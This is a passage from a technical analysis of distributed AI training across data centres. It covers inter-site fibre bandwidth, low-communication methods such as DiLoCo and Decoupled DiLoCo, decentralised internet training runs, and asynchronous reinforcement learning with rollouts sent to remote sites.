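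Microsoft has not published the link's bandwidth, but it reports in *Infinite scale* that it added more than 120,000 fibre-miles across the United States in one year. Part of the dedicated network runs on fibre that it bought years ago, according to its other announcement. Epoch AI's ring would take about 716,000 fibre-miles, roughly six times what Microsoft added that year.

The same number gives a rough ceiling for the link between Atlanta and Wisconsin. If all 120,000 fibre-miles lay along that 1,100 km route, they would make 88 pairs, which at 51.2 Tbps each would carry 4.5 Pbps. The new fibre's real capacity on this route must be lower, because Microsoft spread the fibre over a national network. The ceiling also excludes any older fibre that Microsoft could light.

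Microsoft says it can assign pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production to different sites, so the network could be worth its cost even if no single pretraining run ever spans both sites.

WhiteFiber, a much smaller company, started selling access to a two-site cluster in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that the cluster connects two data centres 83 km apart over 12 strands of dark fibre rented from Zayo. The company claims 136 Tbps of bandwidth and a guaranteed round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, which is plausible because light in fibre takes 0.83 milliseconds to travel that distance both ways.

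If 136 Tbps is the capacity in one direction, each of the six fibre pairs carries about 23 Tbps. That is less than half the rate Epoch AI assumed, so its ring would need about 265 pairs per link instead of 120. The extra fibre would cost only about $40 million, but each added pair would also need its own amplifiers.

WhiteFiber's link is still fast enough for a model of the size developers train today. It could send the gradient of DeepSeek-V3, at 16 bits per parameter, in about 0.08 seconds. In principle, two nearby sites could therefore train such a model synchronously over six rented fibre pairs.

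Zayo and Nvidia announced a plan in August 2026 for more than 8,000 new route-miles, including six new long-distance routes and extra capacity in ten existing markets. Casper reports that Zayo will build, own and run the network, with Nvidia as a customer using much of the capacity and the rest sold to others. The planned routes total more than two and a half times the length of Epoch AI's ring. At Epoch AI's price for underground installation, 8,000 miles of new trench would cost nearly $700 million, though the upgrades to existing routes should need less digging. The companies have not said how many strands Nvidia will use, so its bandwidth cannot be estimated from the route length.

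In 2026 Google introduced Virgo, a network architecture for AI workloads that have outgrown the space and power of one data centre. Tom's Hardware reports that Google wants to operate a whole campus as a single system, with separate networks for traffic between chips, between servers and between data centres. By that description, Virgo mainly joins buildings within one site. Tom's Hardware also groups it with other new "scale-across" designs, including routers, switch chips and optical equipment that Cisco and Marvell are developing for clusters in different regions.

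### The missing measurement

A developer can measure how much distance slows training by training the same model on the same number of chips, first at one site and then split between two, and comparing the step times. Nvidia did this with 3,072 GPUs. No developer appears to have published such a comparison for a frontier run across distant sites, so the utilisation lost in such a run is unknown.

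The loss could be larger than Nvidia's 4%. Researchers from Ohio State University warned at a supercomputing conference in November 2026 that congestion, lost data and synchronisation can all slow a divided cluster, even one with fast links. Nvidia says its long-distance networking equipment nearly doubles the performance of its communication software, according to insideHPC. If that is accurate, ordinary equipment leaves much of a link's potential unused.

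Without measurements, observers have tried to use companies' behaviour to infer how large the loss from training across sites is. Transformer argued in September 2025 that it is probably substantial, because developers keep building giant data centres despite the difficulty of finding enough power for them. This is weak evidence, because a single campus has other advantages. Epoch AI points out that one large site involves fewer permitting authorities and simpler engineering. It can also run any future training method that needs heavy communication, which linked sites might not be able to do.

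## Local updates: synchronising less often

A developer who cannot get enough fibre between distant sites can change the training method so that the sites exchange less data. In local-update training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

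### The DiLoCo algorithm

DiLoCo nests one training loop inside another. An inner optimiser (a rule for updating the parameters, usually AdamW) makes ordinary updates at each site, and an outer optimiser combines the results. Copies of the model at the same site synchronise at every step over the local network and count as a single replica.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, give the steps:

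1. All replicas start a round with the same parameters.
2. Each replica takes H training steps alone, on its own share of the text. In most of their experiments, H was 30.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the ones it had at the start of the round. This gives a list of differences, one per parameter, which researchers call the outer gradient.
4. An all-reduce between the sites averages these lists.
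5. The outer optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and applies it to the parameters from the start of the round. Every replica takes the result and begins the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00, and four replicas move it to 0.90, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.06, and their average is 0.07. Simply applying the average would give 0.93, the mean of the four replicas. DiLoCo instead uses momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds:

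record = 0.9 × old record + average difference

new value = starting value − outer learning rate × (average difference + 0.9 × record)

If the old record is 0.05 and the outer learning rate is 0.6, the record becomes 0.115 and the parameter moves to about 0.896. The parameter moves further than it did in any single replica because earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. Douillard and colleagues found that this momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

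The idea of local updates comes from federated learning, which trains one model on many phones or other devices without collecting their data in one place. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that federated averaging with one step per round is the same as ordinary data-parallel training.

Each DiLoCo round sends one number per parameter between the sites, as much as a single gradient exchange. Ordinary training does this at every step and DiLoCo once every H steps, so

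average traffic per step = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ H

The trillion-parameter model from the two-site example would send 2 terabytes once every 30 steps, an average of about 67 gigabytes per step. The travel delay between the sites also occurs only once per round.

### Smaller and steadier transfers

DiLoCo cuts average traffic but not peak traffic. The link is idle for 30 steps, then carries the updates for every parameter at once while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, spreads the transfer out by dividing the parameters into fragments that take turns synchronising, each once every H steps. With 24 fragments and H at 24, the sites exchange one fragment at every step. The chips keep training while a fragment crosses the link and apply the result a step or two later, which barely affects the quality of the model.

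The sites can also compress what they send by using fewer bits per number. Google researchers tried this on a model with 2 billion parameters. Cutting from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09%, but cutting to 2 bits raised it by 32% and to 1 bit by 83%. At 4 bits, the average score on seven image tests fell from 36.6 to 34.4, and one test accounted for more than half of the drop.

Another kind of compression, sparsification, sends only the largest changes. If the changes to four parameters are 0.50, 0.02, −0.30 and 0.04, the site might send only 0.50 and −0.30. With error feedback, the site keeps the 0.02 and 0.04 and adds them to the next round's changes, so small changes that go in the same direction every round add up and are eventually sent.

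Some methods compress the exchange at every step instead of using local updates. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) sends only the fast-moving parts of each gradient between groups of chips. It reports about the same loss as with full gradients and considerably faster training.

The following table applies local updates to Epoch AI's 10 GW scenario, which has 23 sites, 72 trillion parameters and 4.8-second steps.

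| Method | Time to send the data | Bandwidth per link |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronising at every step, 5% delay | 0.21 s | 5.4 Pbps |
| DiLoCo with H = 30, 5% delay | 7.2 s | 160 Tbps |
| Streaming DiLoCo with H = 30, sending continuously | 144 s | 8 Tbps |
| The same with 4 bits per parameter | 144 s | 2 Tbps |

A single fibre pair carries about 51 Tbps, so either streaming version would leave most of one pair unused.

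### What it costs to synchronise less often

Replicas that train separately diverge, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* describes this as a reduction in "aggregation quality".

Charles and colleagues measured the loss of quality most systematically. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas. For each combination they tried many learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result. Every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with H set to 30. They then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which would have taken too much compute to tune, and trained those on up to four replicas.

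The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with ordinary training. Lower is better.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.22% | −0.18% | +0.18% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

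Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. The gap between the two shrinks with each increase in size up to 2.4 billion parameters. With four replicas, though, it is no smaller at 10 billion parameters (0.29%) than at 2.4 billion (0.26% before rounding). The two largest models used predicted settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

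The comparison with ordinary training also makes DiLoCo look slightly better than it should. DiLoCo with one replica saves no communication, yet it beat ordinary training at every model size because the outer momentum helps by itself. A developer with a single site could use that momentum too. At 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo with eight replicas was 1.1% worse than ordinary training but 1.5% worse than DiLoCo with one replica.

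#### Converting loss into compute

A 1% higher loss matters because loss falls so slowly with scale that making up even a small difference takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from the same study that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much to train an equally good model.

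The conversion can be checked for each size. In Charles and colleagues' fit for ordinary training, loss falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.0953. Training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, because larger models also train on more text. Therefore

compute needed = (DiLoCo loss ÷ ordinary loss) to the power (2 ÷ 0.0953)

With eight replicas this gives 2.2 times the compute at 35 million parameters, 1.4 times at 550 million and 1.25 times at 2.4 billion. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 times corresponds to a model of about 335 million parameters. Both readings of the data are therefore partly right, because eight replicas need substantially more compute, but the extra compute shrank as the models grew. With four replicas the penalty is about 6% at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters.

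Epoch AI also extrapolates to 10,000 replicas and finds that training would need six times the compute, or 1.5 times as much for each eightfold increase in replicas. This estimate, which Epoch AI calls naive, matters mainly for projects that combine thousands of small participants, since a company with a few very large sites needs only a few replicas. Such a company could also connect neighbouring sites with fast links so that each group acts as one replica, and use local updates only between groups.

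However, even a 6% penalty is expensive at the largest scale. The data centres and racks in the 10 GW scenario cost about $240 billion, and 6% of that is over $14 billion, whereas the fibre network would cost perhaps $4.6 billion. A developer who can get the fibre in time would probably do better to synchronise at every step. Local updates make more sense when permits would delay the fibre for years, or when failures are a bigger problem than bandwidth.

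#### How rarely can the replicas synchronise?

Charles and colleagues also varied H from 1 to 300. Synchronising at every step through the outer optimiser (H = 1) gave the worst results. Among larger values of H, loss rose with H, but less for larger models, which suggests that large models could synchronise quite rarely. The pattern was much the same when they trained on 4 or 16 times as much text per parameter, which is closer to how developers train models for wide use.

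Larger batches cut communication further. According to the fitted formulas, the best batch size for a 10-billion-parameter model on four replicas is about 4.6 times the best for ordinary training, so the number of synchronisations falls by a factor of about 140 instead of 30.

In their simulation of Llama 3 405B, with 26-second steps, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time took 324 Gbps with ordinary training and 34 Gbps with H at 100. That is about a tenfold saving, less than H alone would suggest. The gradient takes 20 seconds to cross a 324 Gbps link, so the simulation must let ordinary training compute during the exchange, while DiLoCo's replicas mostly wait. Streaming DiLoCo removes most of that waiting.

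### Decoupled DiLoCo

In plain and Streaming DiLoCo, every replica must finish a round before any can continue, so one slow or broken site delays the rest. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, announced in April 2026, lets each site keep training when others are slow or broken. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

1. The developer divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model and never waits for the others.
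2. A central program, the synchroniser, holds the reference copy of the model. It needs little computing and runs on ordinary processors, which are more reliable than AI chips.
3. At each step, one of 24 fragments is due. The synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported. In most experiments the quorum was one, and the synchroniser then allowed up to one more step for others to join.
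4. The synchroniser combines the fragments it has received, applies the outer optimiser and sends out the result. Each learner replaces its own version of the fragment when the new one arrives.
5. A learner that has been offline for too long copies the model from a healthy learner and rejoins.

Learners that have done more work count for more:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

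A learner that takes 24 steps of 1 million tokens each gets a weight of 24 trillion, and one that takes only 12 such steps gets 12 trillion. A learner that takes 24 steps of half a million tokens, because half its chips have failed, gets 6 trillion. It has processed as much text as the learner with 12 steps, but its smaller batches make each step less reliable.

The learners' changes to the weights are nearly at right angles to one another. Averaging eight of them gives a change only about 35% as long as each one (1 ÷ √8), so the outer optimiser would need retuning whenever the number of learners changed. Douillard, Rush and colleagues avoid this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners, this raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tests.

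They also mixed two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest and some random speed variation on top.

| Rule for the synchroniser | Share of time spent usefully | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed after one learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed after one, with a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

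Without the short wait, the synchroniser usually combined only one learner at a time, and the model suffered badly.

#### The bandwidth figures

Google's main comparison puts bandwidth at 0.84 Gbps for Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 Gbps for ordinary training across eight data centres. Both figures come from a simulation of a model with 5 billion parameters and one-second steps, in which the chips compute 95% of the time. With five-second steps, the figures fall to 0.17 and 40 Gbps.

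The ratio is about 236. Synchronising each fragment every 24 steps accounts for a factor of 24, and using 4 bits instead of 16 accounts for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the time allowed for each transfer, since a fragment can take nearly two steps to cross the link, while a gradient has to cross in about 0.7 seconds.

The 0.84 Gbps figure looks too low, however. Sending 5 billion parameters at 4 bits each around a one-way ring of eight sites puts 35 gigabits on each link, or about 1.5 Gbps over 24 seconds. The simulation probably treats each fragment as having the full link bandwidth, although two are always in transit. Even with this corrected, ordinary training would need more than 100 times as much bandwidth.

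Google also ran a real test, training a model with 12 billion parameters on eight learners in four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Steps took about as long as with all eight learners in one data centre. According to Douillard, training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation over the same links. The technical paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody would run a large conventional job across regions without first arranging more bandwidth. The test measured only speed, and Google did not publish the quality of the finished model.

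#### The quality of the models

Google's announcement gives average benchmark scores of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for ordinary training. These closely match the paper's averages over seven text and seven image tests for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens with eight learners and simulated failures. They are not scores for the 12-billion-parameter model.

Longer training seems to favour the method. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens scored slightly lower on text tests than its conventionally trained counterpart (54.4 against 55.1), but at 1.3 trillion tokens it scored slightly higher (64.9 against 64.5). The method also worked on mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters, which was less certain in advance because each learner can balance the work among the experts only in its own copy of the model.

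Results after fine-tuning were mixed. Without simulated failures, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored higher than the ordinary one on a set of school mathematics problems (35.4 against 23.8) but lower on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4). Differences this large in both directions suggest that the tests are noisy at this size. Acker and colleagues reported in 2025 that their version of DiLoCo was worse than ordinary training even before fine-tuning.

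#### Useful time when chips fail

Google's other main result is that Decoupled DiLoCo spends 88% of its time on useful work when many chips fail, against 27% for ordinary training. These figures also come from a simulation, in which 1.2 million chips each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. The 27% is for training software that has to stop until failed chips are working again. Google's software for Gemini 2.5 can continue with the remaining chips, and that kind of training reaches 58% in the simulation.

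| Simulated chips | Ordinary, cannot drop failed chips | Ordinary, can drop them | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total do as well as ordinary training with 150,000, because each learner has 150,000 chips and a failure stops only one learner.

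Google's simulation assumes a high failure rate. Meta's engineers expected a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or about one per chip every 3.4 years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 350,000 do in the simulation. Ordinary training that can drop failed chips would then do useful work a little under 80% of the time, and Decoupled DiLoCo about 95%. That gap is much smaller than the one between 27% and 88%.

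The same flexibility lets a developer add spare chips at other sites during a run. Google tested this by quadrupling the number of learners for part of a run, with the added learners doing half of the total computing. The run finished in 62% of the normal time, compared with 80% for ordinary training with added chips. The theoretical minimum was 50% or slightly more.

### Adding up updates inside the network

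In *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, published in August 2026, Shah and Blier propose having the network itself do part of the work. Both work for the DoubleZero Foundation, which promotes a fibre network that has the hardware they recommend.

If nine sites send their updates directly to one another, each site sends eight copies and receives eight streams. All of this traffic passes through the site's connection to the wider network, which is often the most expensive link. In one design, each site instead sends one copy, which the network duplicates along the way. Programmable chips at the edge of the network add up the incoming streams and pass a single total to the site. These chips need enough memory to hold early updates until those from more distant cities arrive.

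One simulation used nine cities on three continents, a 1-gigabyte model and 20 Gbps connections to the sites. When the network chips had no memory, the best plan was to exchange updates in groups of three, first within each continent and then between continents. A round took 565 milliseconds, and after two rounds every site had the others' updates. With 32 gigabytes of memory, all nine sites could exchange updates at once in 676 milliseconds.

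The sites keep training during the exchange, so they work with parameters about a second out of date, but their chips avoid the idle time of ordinary training, which was 80% in the simulation.

Shah and Blier trained no model and describe the work as "primarily theoretical". They also assume, without testing it, that training suffers in proportion to how outdated the parameters are. One gigabyte is also far smaller than the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would need 400 seconds just to leave the site at 20 Gbps. A ring all-reduce already keeps the traffic on each link below twice the size of the model, so adding up updates in the network would save less than half of that volume, though it would also avoid many successive trips between continents.

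*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested partial exchanges in training. Its replicas' parameters never match exactly. Each replica mixes its parameters with those of some of the others in the background and stops only for a smaller exchange of the latest changes. The models trained about as well as with DiLoCo, the chips spent less time idle, and failed connections disrupted the runs less.

### Training over the public internet

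In the extreme case, the computers are connected only by ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that, at a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbps, exchanging each update of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

Local updates and compression make such training possible for smaller models. Prime Intellect, a company that organises shared training, trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens using computers on three continents. Participants took 100 steps alone, then exchanged updates compressed to 8 bits per parameter. They computed for about 38 minutes and synchronised for 7, so the chips were busy 84% of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as a conventionally trained model from the same period with similar training compute.

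The largest finished run appears to be Covenant-72B, which a project called Templar announced in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and participants earned cryptocurrency for useful contributions. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that there were about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The cryptocurrency company BlockEden.xyz counts more than 70, perhaps because participants came and went during the run.

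BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a run in which each participant trained alone for 30 steps, then sent only the largest changes at 2 bits each, which made the updates more than 146 times smaller. If the comparison is with 32-bit numbers, a full update shrank from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each round took about 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Templar's *checkpoint one*, the project's own progress report on the run, gives the overhead as 6%. It also reports that the software that checked contributions became unstable at this size, which could leave participants out of step.

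Training with 2-bit updates worked for Covenant but failed for Google's model. Error feedback may explain the difference, since Epoch AI lists it as the usual remedy for heavy compression and Google's paper does not mention it.

*Covenant-72B* (2026), the project's technical report, calls the model "broadly competitive" with conventionally trained models of similar size. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, close to the score of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was somewhat dated by 2026. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans to train a far larger model on the same network. That model does not appear to have been finished.

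#### Chips or bandwidth?

Epoch AI expects a shortage of chips to limit these projects more than a shortage of bandwidth. It calculates that sending only a quarter of the changes, in 4-bit form, would allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1 over the same connections. Training a model that size would take about 64 times the compute. Exchanging updates while computing continues would roughly double the model size again. Covenant, which was still training when Epoch AI published this estimate, is about seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

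Chips are harder to come by. In late 2025, Covenant's network was the largest that Epoch AI could find, and it ran at about 9e17 FLOP per second, roughly 300 times slower than a leading AI data centre. Epoch AI looked at two other projects for an idea of how far such networks could grow:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for simulations of proteins, reached 2.4e18 FLOP per second at its peak. In 100 days that would amount to about 2e25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's training run.
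- The machines that secure the Bitcoin network cost about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a run of about 3e27 FLOP.

Shared training runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. At those rates, shared runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts the growth will last that long and does not expect them to catch up this decade. Large companies have little reason to join shared runs because they can build data centres that use their chips more efficiently. Volunteers and small companies would have to supply most of the hardware, and combining thousands of replicas would make their training less efficient.

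### No test near frontier size

The published tests are all far smaller than the runs for which local updates would matter most.

| Test | Largest model | Training compute | Comparison with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion parameters | 1.2e22 FLOP | Loss, with up to 4 replicas |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, main quality test | 5 billion | 3e22 FLOP | Benchmarks, with 8 learners |
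| Decoupled DiLoCo, four regions | 12 billion | not published | Speed only |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6e22 FLOP | Other developers' models |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8e23 FLOP | Other developers' models |

Training Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP, a thousand times as much as Covenant. The largest test in the table that trained the same model with and without local updates and compared their quality used about 1/17,000 as much compute as Grok 4.

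The results so far give some reason for optimism, since the penalty either shrinks or stays small as models grow, and a company with a few large sites needs few replicas. But training with eight replicas has been compared with ordinary training only on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and small penalties are hard to measure in noisy benchmarks. Charles and colleagues tried dozens of settings on their smaller models, which a frontier developer cannot afford to do at full size. *DistP* (2026) proposes a way to transfer settings from small local-update runs to larger ones. Even with good settings, a developer would be risking hundreds of millions of dollars on a run based on results from models thousands of times cheaper to train.

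## Reinforcement learning and other work that needs little bandwidth between sites

Much of the computing that AI developers do besides pretraining needs little bandwidth between sites. The biggest example is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, called rollouts, and each group of chips that holds a copy of the model can do this without exchanging data with other groups.

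| Work | What the chips need from elsewhere | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Gradients from the other replicas | Every step, typically every few seconds |
| Update steps in reinforcement learning | Gradients from the other replicas, and finished rollouts | Gradients at every update, rollouts once per batch |
| Rollouts | New weights (the model's parameters) | Every few minutes to every few hours |
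| Synthetic data, which a model writes for later training | Weights of the model that writes it | Once per model |
| Experiments | Code and training data | Once per experiment |
| Serving users | Weights, and the users' requests | Weights once per release |

Many experiments are small training runs, so the chips within one experiment must be close together, but different experiments can run at different sites.

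### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a run by Prime Intellect that trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming problems. Each step had four parts:

1. Rollout machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, or 4,096 answers in all.
2. Software checked the answers and gave 1 to a correct one and 0 to a wrong one.
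3. The trainer, a separate cluster, compared each answer with the average for its problem. If 4 of the 16 were correct, the average was 0.25, so correct answers were 0.75 above it and wrong ones 0.25 below. The trainer then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, in eight updates of 512 answers each.
4. The trainer sent the new weights to the rollout machines.

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the trainer waits for the rollouts, and the rollout machines wait for the new weights. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, both run continuously, and the rollouts come from a slightly old copy of the model. For example, the trainer might be on step 12 while it learns from answers the model wrote with its weights from step 10. Only new weights and finished text have to travel between the sites, and neither side stops during the transfer.

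The old copy can still produce useful answers, because a correct answer is correct no matter which version of the model wrote it. Jaghouar and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With rollouts up to four steps old, its rewards rose as they did in synchronous training. That is a small model, and some developers prefer to keep training synchronous. *Seer* (2025) presents a synchronous system that runs rollouts and training on the same machines, so that the training algorithm remains exact. Epoch AI points out that asynchronous training also needs some extra computing, because the trainer has to run each answer through the current model again.

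### A trillion-parameter model every five minutes

Suppose a developer sends the 2 terabytes of weights of a trillion-parameter model to a distant rollout site every five minutes, and spreads each transfer over the whole interval. The link then needs

16,000 gigabits ÷ 300 seconds = 53 Gbps.

The developer can cut this much further by sending only the weights that changed. Updates in reinforcement learning are tiny, and the 16-bit format that rollout machines commonly use is coarse. Just above 0.5, for example, it can store 0.5039 and 0.5078 but nothing in between, so an update of about 0.000001 usually leaves the stored number unchanged. The trainer keeps a more precise copy, in which small updates add up until the 16-bit number changes.

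Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports an average change of 20 GiB, or about 2%, in a 1,024 GiB checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Fireworks AI sells rollout capacity and so has a commercial interest in this result, but other groups found similar results. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports 60 to 101 times less traffic for models with 8 to 671 billion parameters.

The table compares these transfers with exchanging gradients for the same model at every 5-second training step.

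| What crosses the link | Data per transfer | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, with chips waiting for 5% of each step | 2 TB every 5 s | 64 Tbps |
| Gradients, with the exchange overlapping the whole step | 2 TB every 5 s | 3.2 Tbps |
| All the weights | 2 TB every 5 min | 53 Gbps |
| Only the changed weights | 40 GB every 5 min | 1.1 Gbps |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, since both spread the transfer over the whole interval. Sending weights needs a sixtieth of the bandwidth because it happens a sixtieth as often. Delivering the weights within 30 seconds needs ten times the bandwidth in the last two rows, which is still less than one 800 Gbps wavelength on a fibre.

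The text sent back for training is small. INTELLECT-2 limited each answer to about 32,000 tokens, so a full batch was at most about half a gigabyte at four bytes per token.

### Trainers and rollouts in separate data centres

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorHub*, tested the arrangement at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 16 GPUs in one data centre, with another 8 GPUs producing rollouts in a second. Each machine had a 200 Gbps connection to the other data centre. Ye and colleagues do not give the distance between the two sites.

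The 8 rollout GPUs held four copies of the model, with two GPUs per copy. With ByteDance's earlier software, every copy fetched its own weights over the link, and the four transfers competed for bandwidth. Each GPU waited 7.8 seconds in a 68-second training step.

TensorHub sends the weights over the link once. The first pair of GPUs fetches them, and the other three pairs copy them over the fast local network. In another version, the rollout site collects the weights in main memory while the GPUs keep working, and the first pair then loads them quickly.

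| | Wait for the first pair | Wait for the other six GPUs | Total GPU time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier software | 7.8 s | 7.8 s | 62 s |
| TensorHub | 2.5 s | 0.45 s | 8 s |
| TensorHub, collecting weights in the background | 0.21 s | 0.45 s | 3 s |

Ye and colleagues report cutting lost time by a factor of up to 19, which matches the last row. The time per training step fell from 68 to 60 seconds.

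This was a small model, and two-thirds of the GPUs were at the trainer's site, where they also produced rollouts between updates. The largest test of TensorHub used a mock trillion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs, but did not cross between data centres. At the speed of the 9-billion-parameter test, sending one copy of the trillion-parameter model, spread over two machines, to another site would take about 66 seconds. ByteDance's steps last from a few minutes to tens of minutes, so background loading could hide that delay too.

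In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues at Nvidia and Aalto University (2026) tested a trillion-parameter model on a much slower connection. They used two Amazon cloud regions where each machine reached at most 5 Gbps. Sending the full model took 87.5 minutes. Sending only the changes took 2.5 to 5 minutes, even though they had artificially altered 3% or 5% of the weights, a larger share than they had measured in real training.

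At that speed, synchronous reinforcement learning, which uses fresh rollouts, can also work across regions. Jiang and colleagues cite a training step for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in which the rollout stage took 12,202 seconds, or 87% of the step. The whole step took nearly four hours, so 300 seconds would add about 2%.

Sending only the changes to the weights saves no time if the link is fast enough. Jiang and colleagues found that above about 200 Gbps, a trainer with 32 GPUs could send all the weights in less time than it needed to find and pack the changes.

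The strongest evidence comes from Composer 2, a commercial model that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, trained from the 1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the run used GPUs in three regions, with rollout clusters in the United States and Europe. At every training step, the trainer uploaded the changed weights, "a handful of gigabytes", to cloud storage, and each rollout cluster downloaded them. The clusters needed no direct connection to the trainer, and the training job survived many partial or full outages of the other services.

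Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, and small numerical differences can make the trainer's copy route a token to different experts than the rollout machines' copy did. Cursor's rollout machines therefore had to send back a record of which experts processed each token, along with the text. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts in each of 58 layers, that record takes 464 bytes per token, over a hundred times as much as the text. For a batch of INTELLECT-2's maximum size, it would come to about 62 gigabytes, more than the changed weights in the worked example. Sending it over five minutes would still take less than 2 Gbps.

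### INTELLECT-2 over the public internet

Prime Intellect's run tested the same method on ordinary internet connections. More than 800 machines contributed rollouts, by Epoch AI's count, while a central cluster that Prime Intellect trusted made all the updates.

The trainer sent out all 62 gigabytes of weights at each step, which took 14 minutes on average at about 590 megabits per second. In the first of the two main experiments, the rollout machines needed another 22 minutes to produce enough checked answers for a batch, so the batch was ready 36 minutes after the trainer began sending the weights. A training step also took about 22 minutes, so this delay was between one and two steps. In the second experiment, which had longer answers, the delay was 43 minutes, or about two steps. The trainer always had older answers to work on, so its GPUs were rarely idle.

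Strangers' machines produced the rollouts, so Prime Intellect also had to check that they had used the right model. Each machine attached a mathematical fingerprint of its calculations, which slowed it by only about 1%.

The rollouts took 4 to 4.5 times as many arithmetic operations as the training, partly by design. If all 16 answers to a problem were right, or all were wrong, none was better than the average and the group was no use for training, so the software discarded it and requested more answers. Prime Intellect's ratio therefore does not apply directly to other developers.

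The finished model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its score on the 2025 competition barely changed, and it got slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute this partly to QwQ-32B's earlier reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. They did not train the same model in one place for comparison, so the run shows that the network was fast enough but does not rule out harm from the rollouts' age at this size.

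For its next and larger run, INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect used a central cluster.

### How much frontier compute goes to reinforcement learning

Whether this matters for the largest runs depends on what share of their computing goes to rollouts. Developers rarely publish that share, and the evidence is weak.

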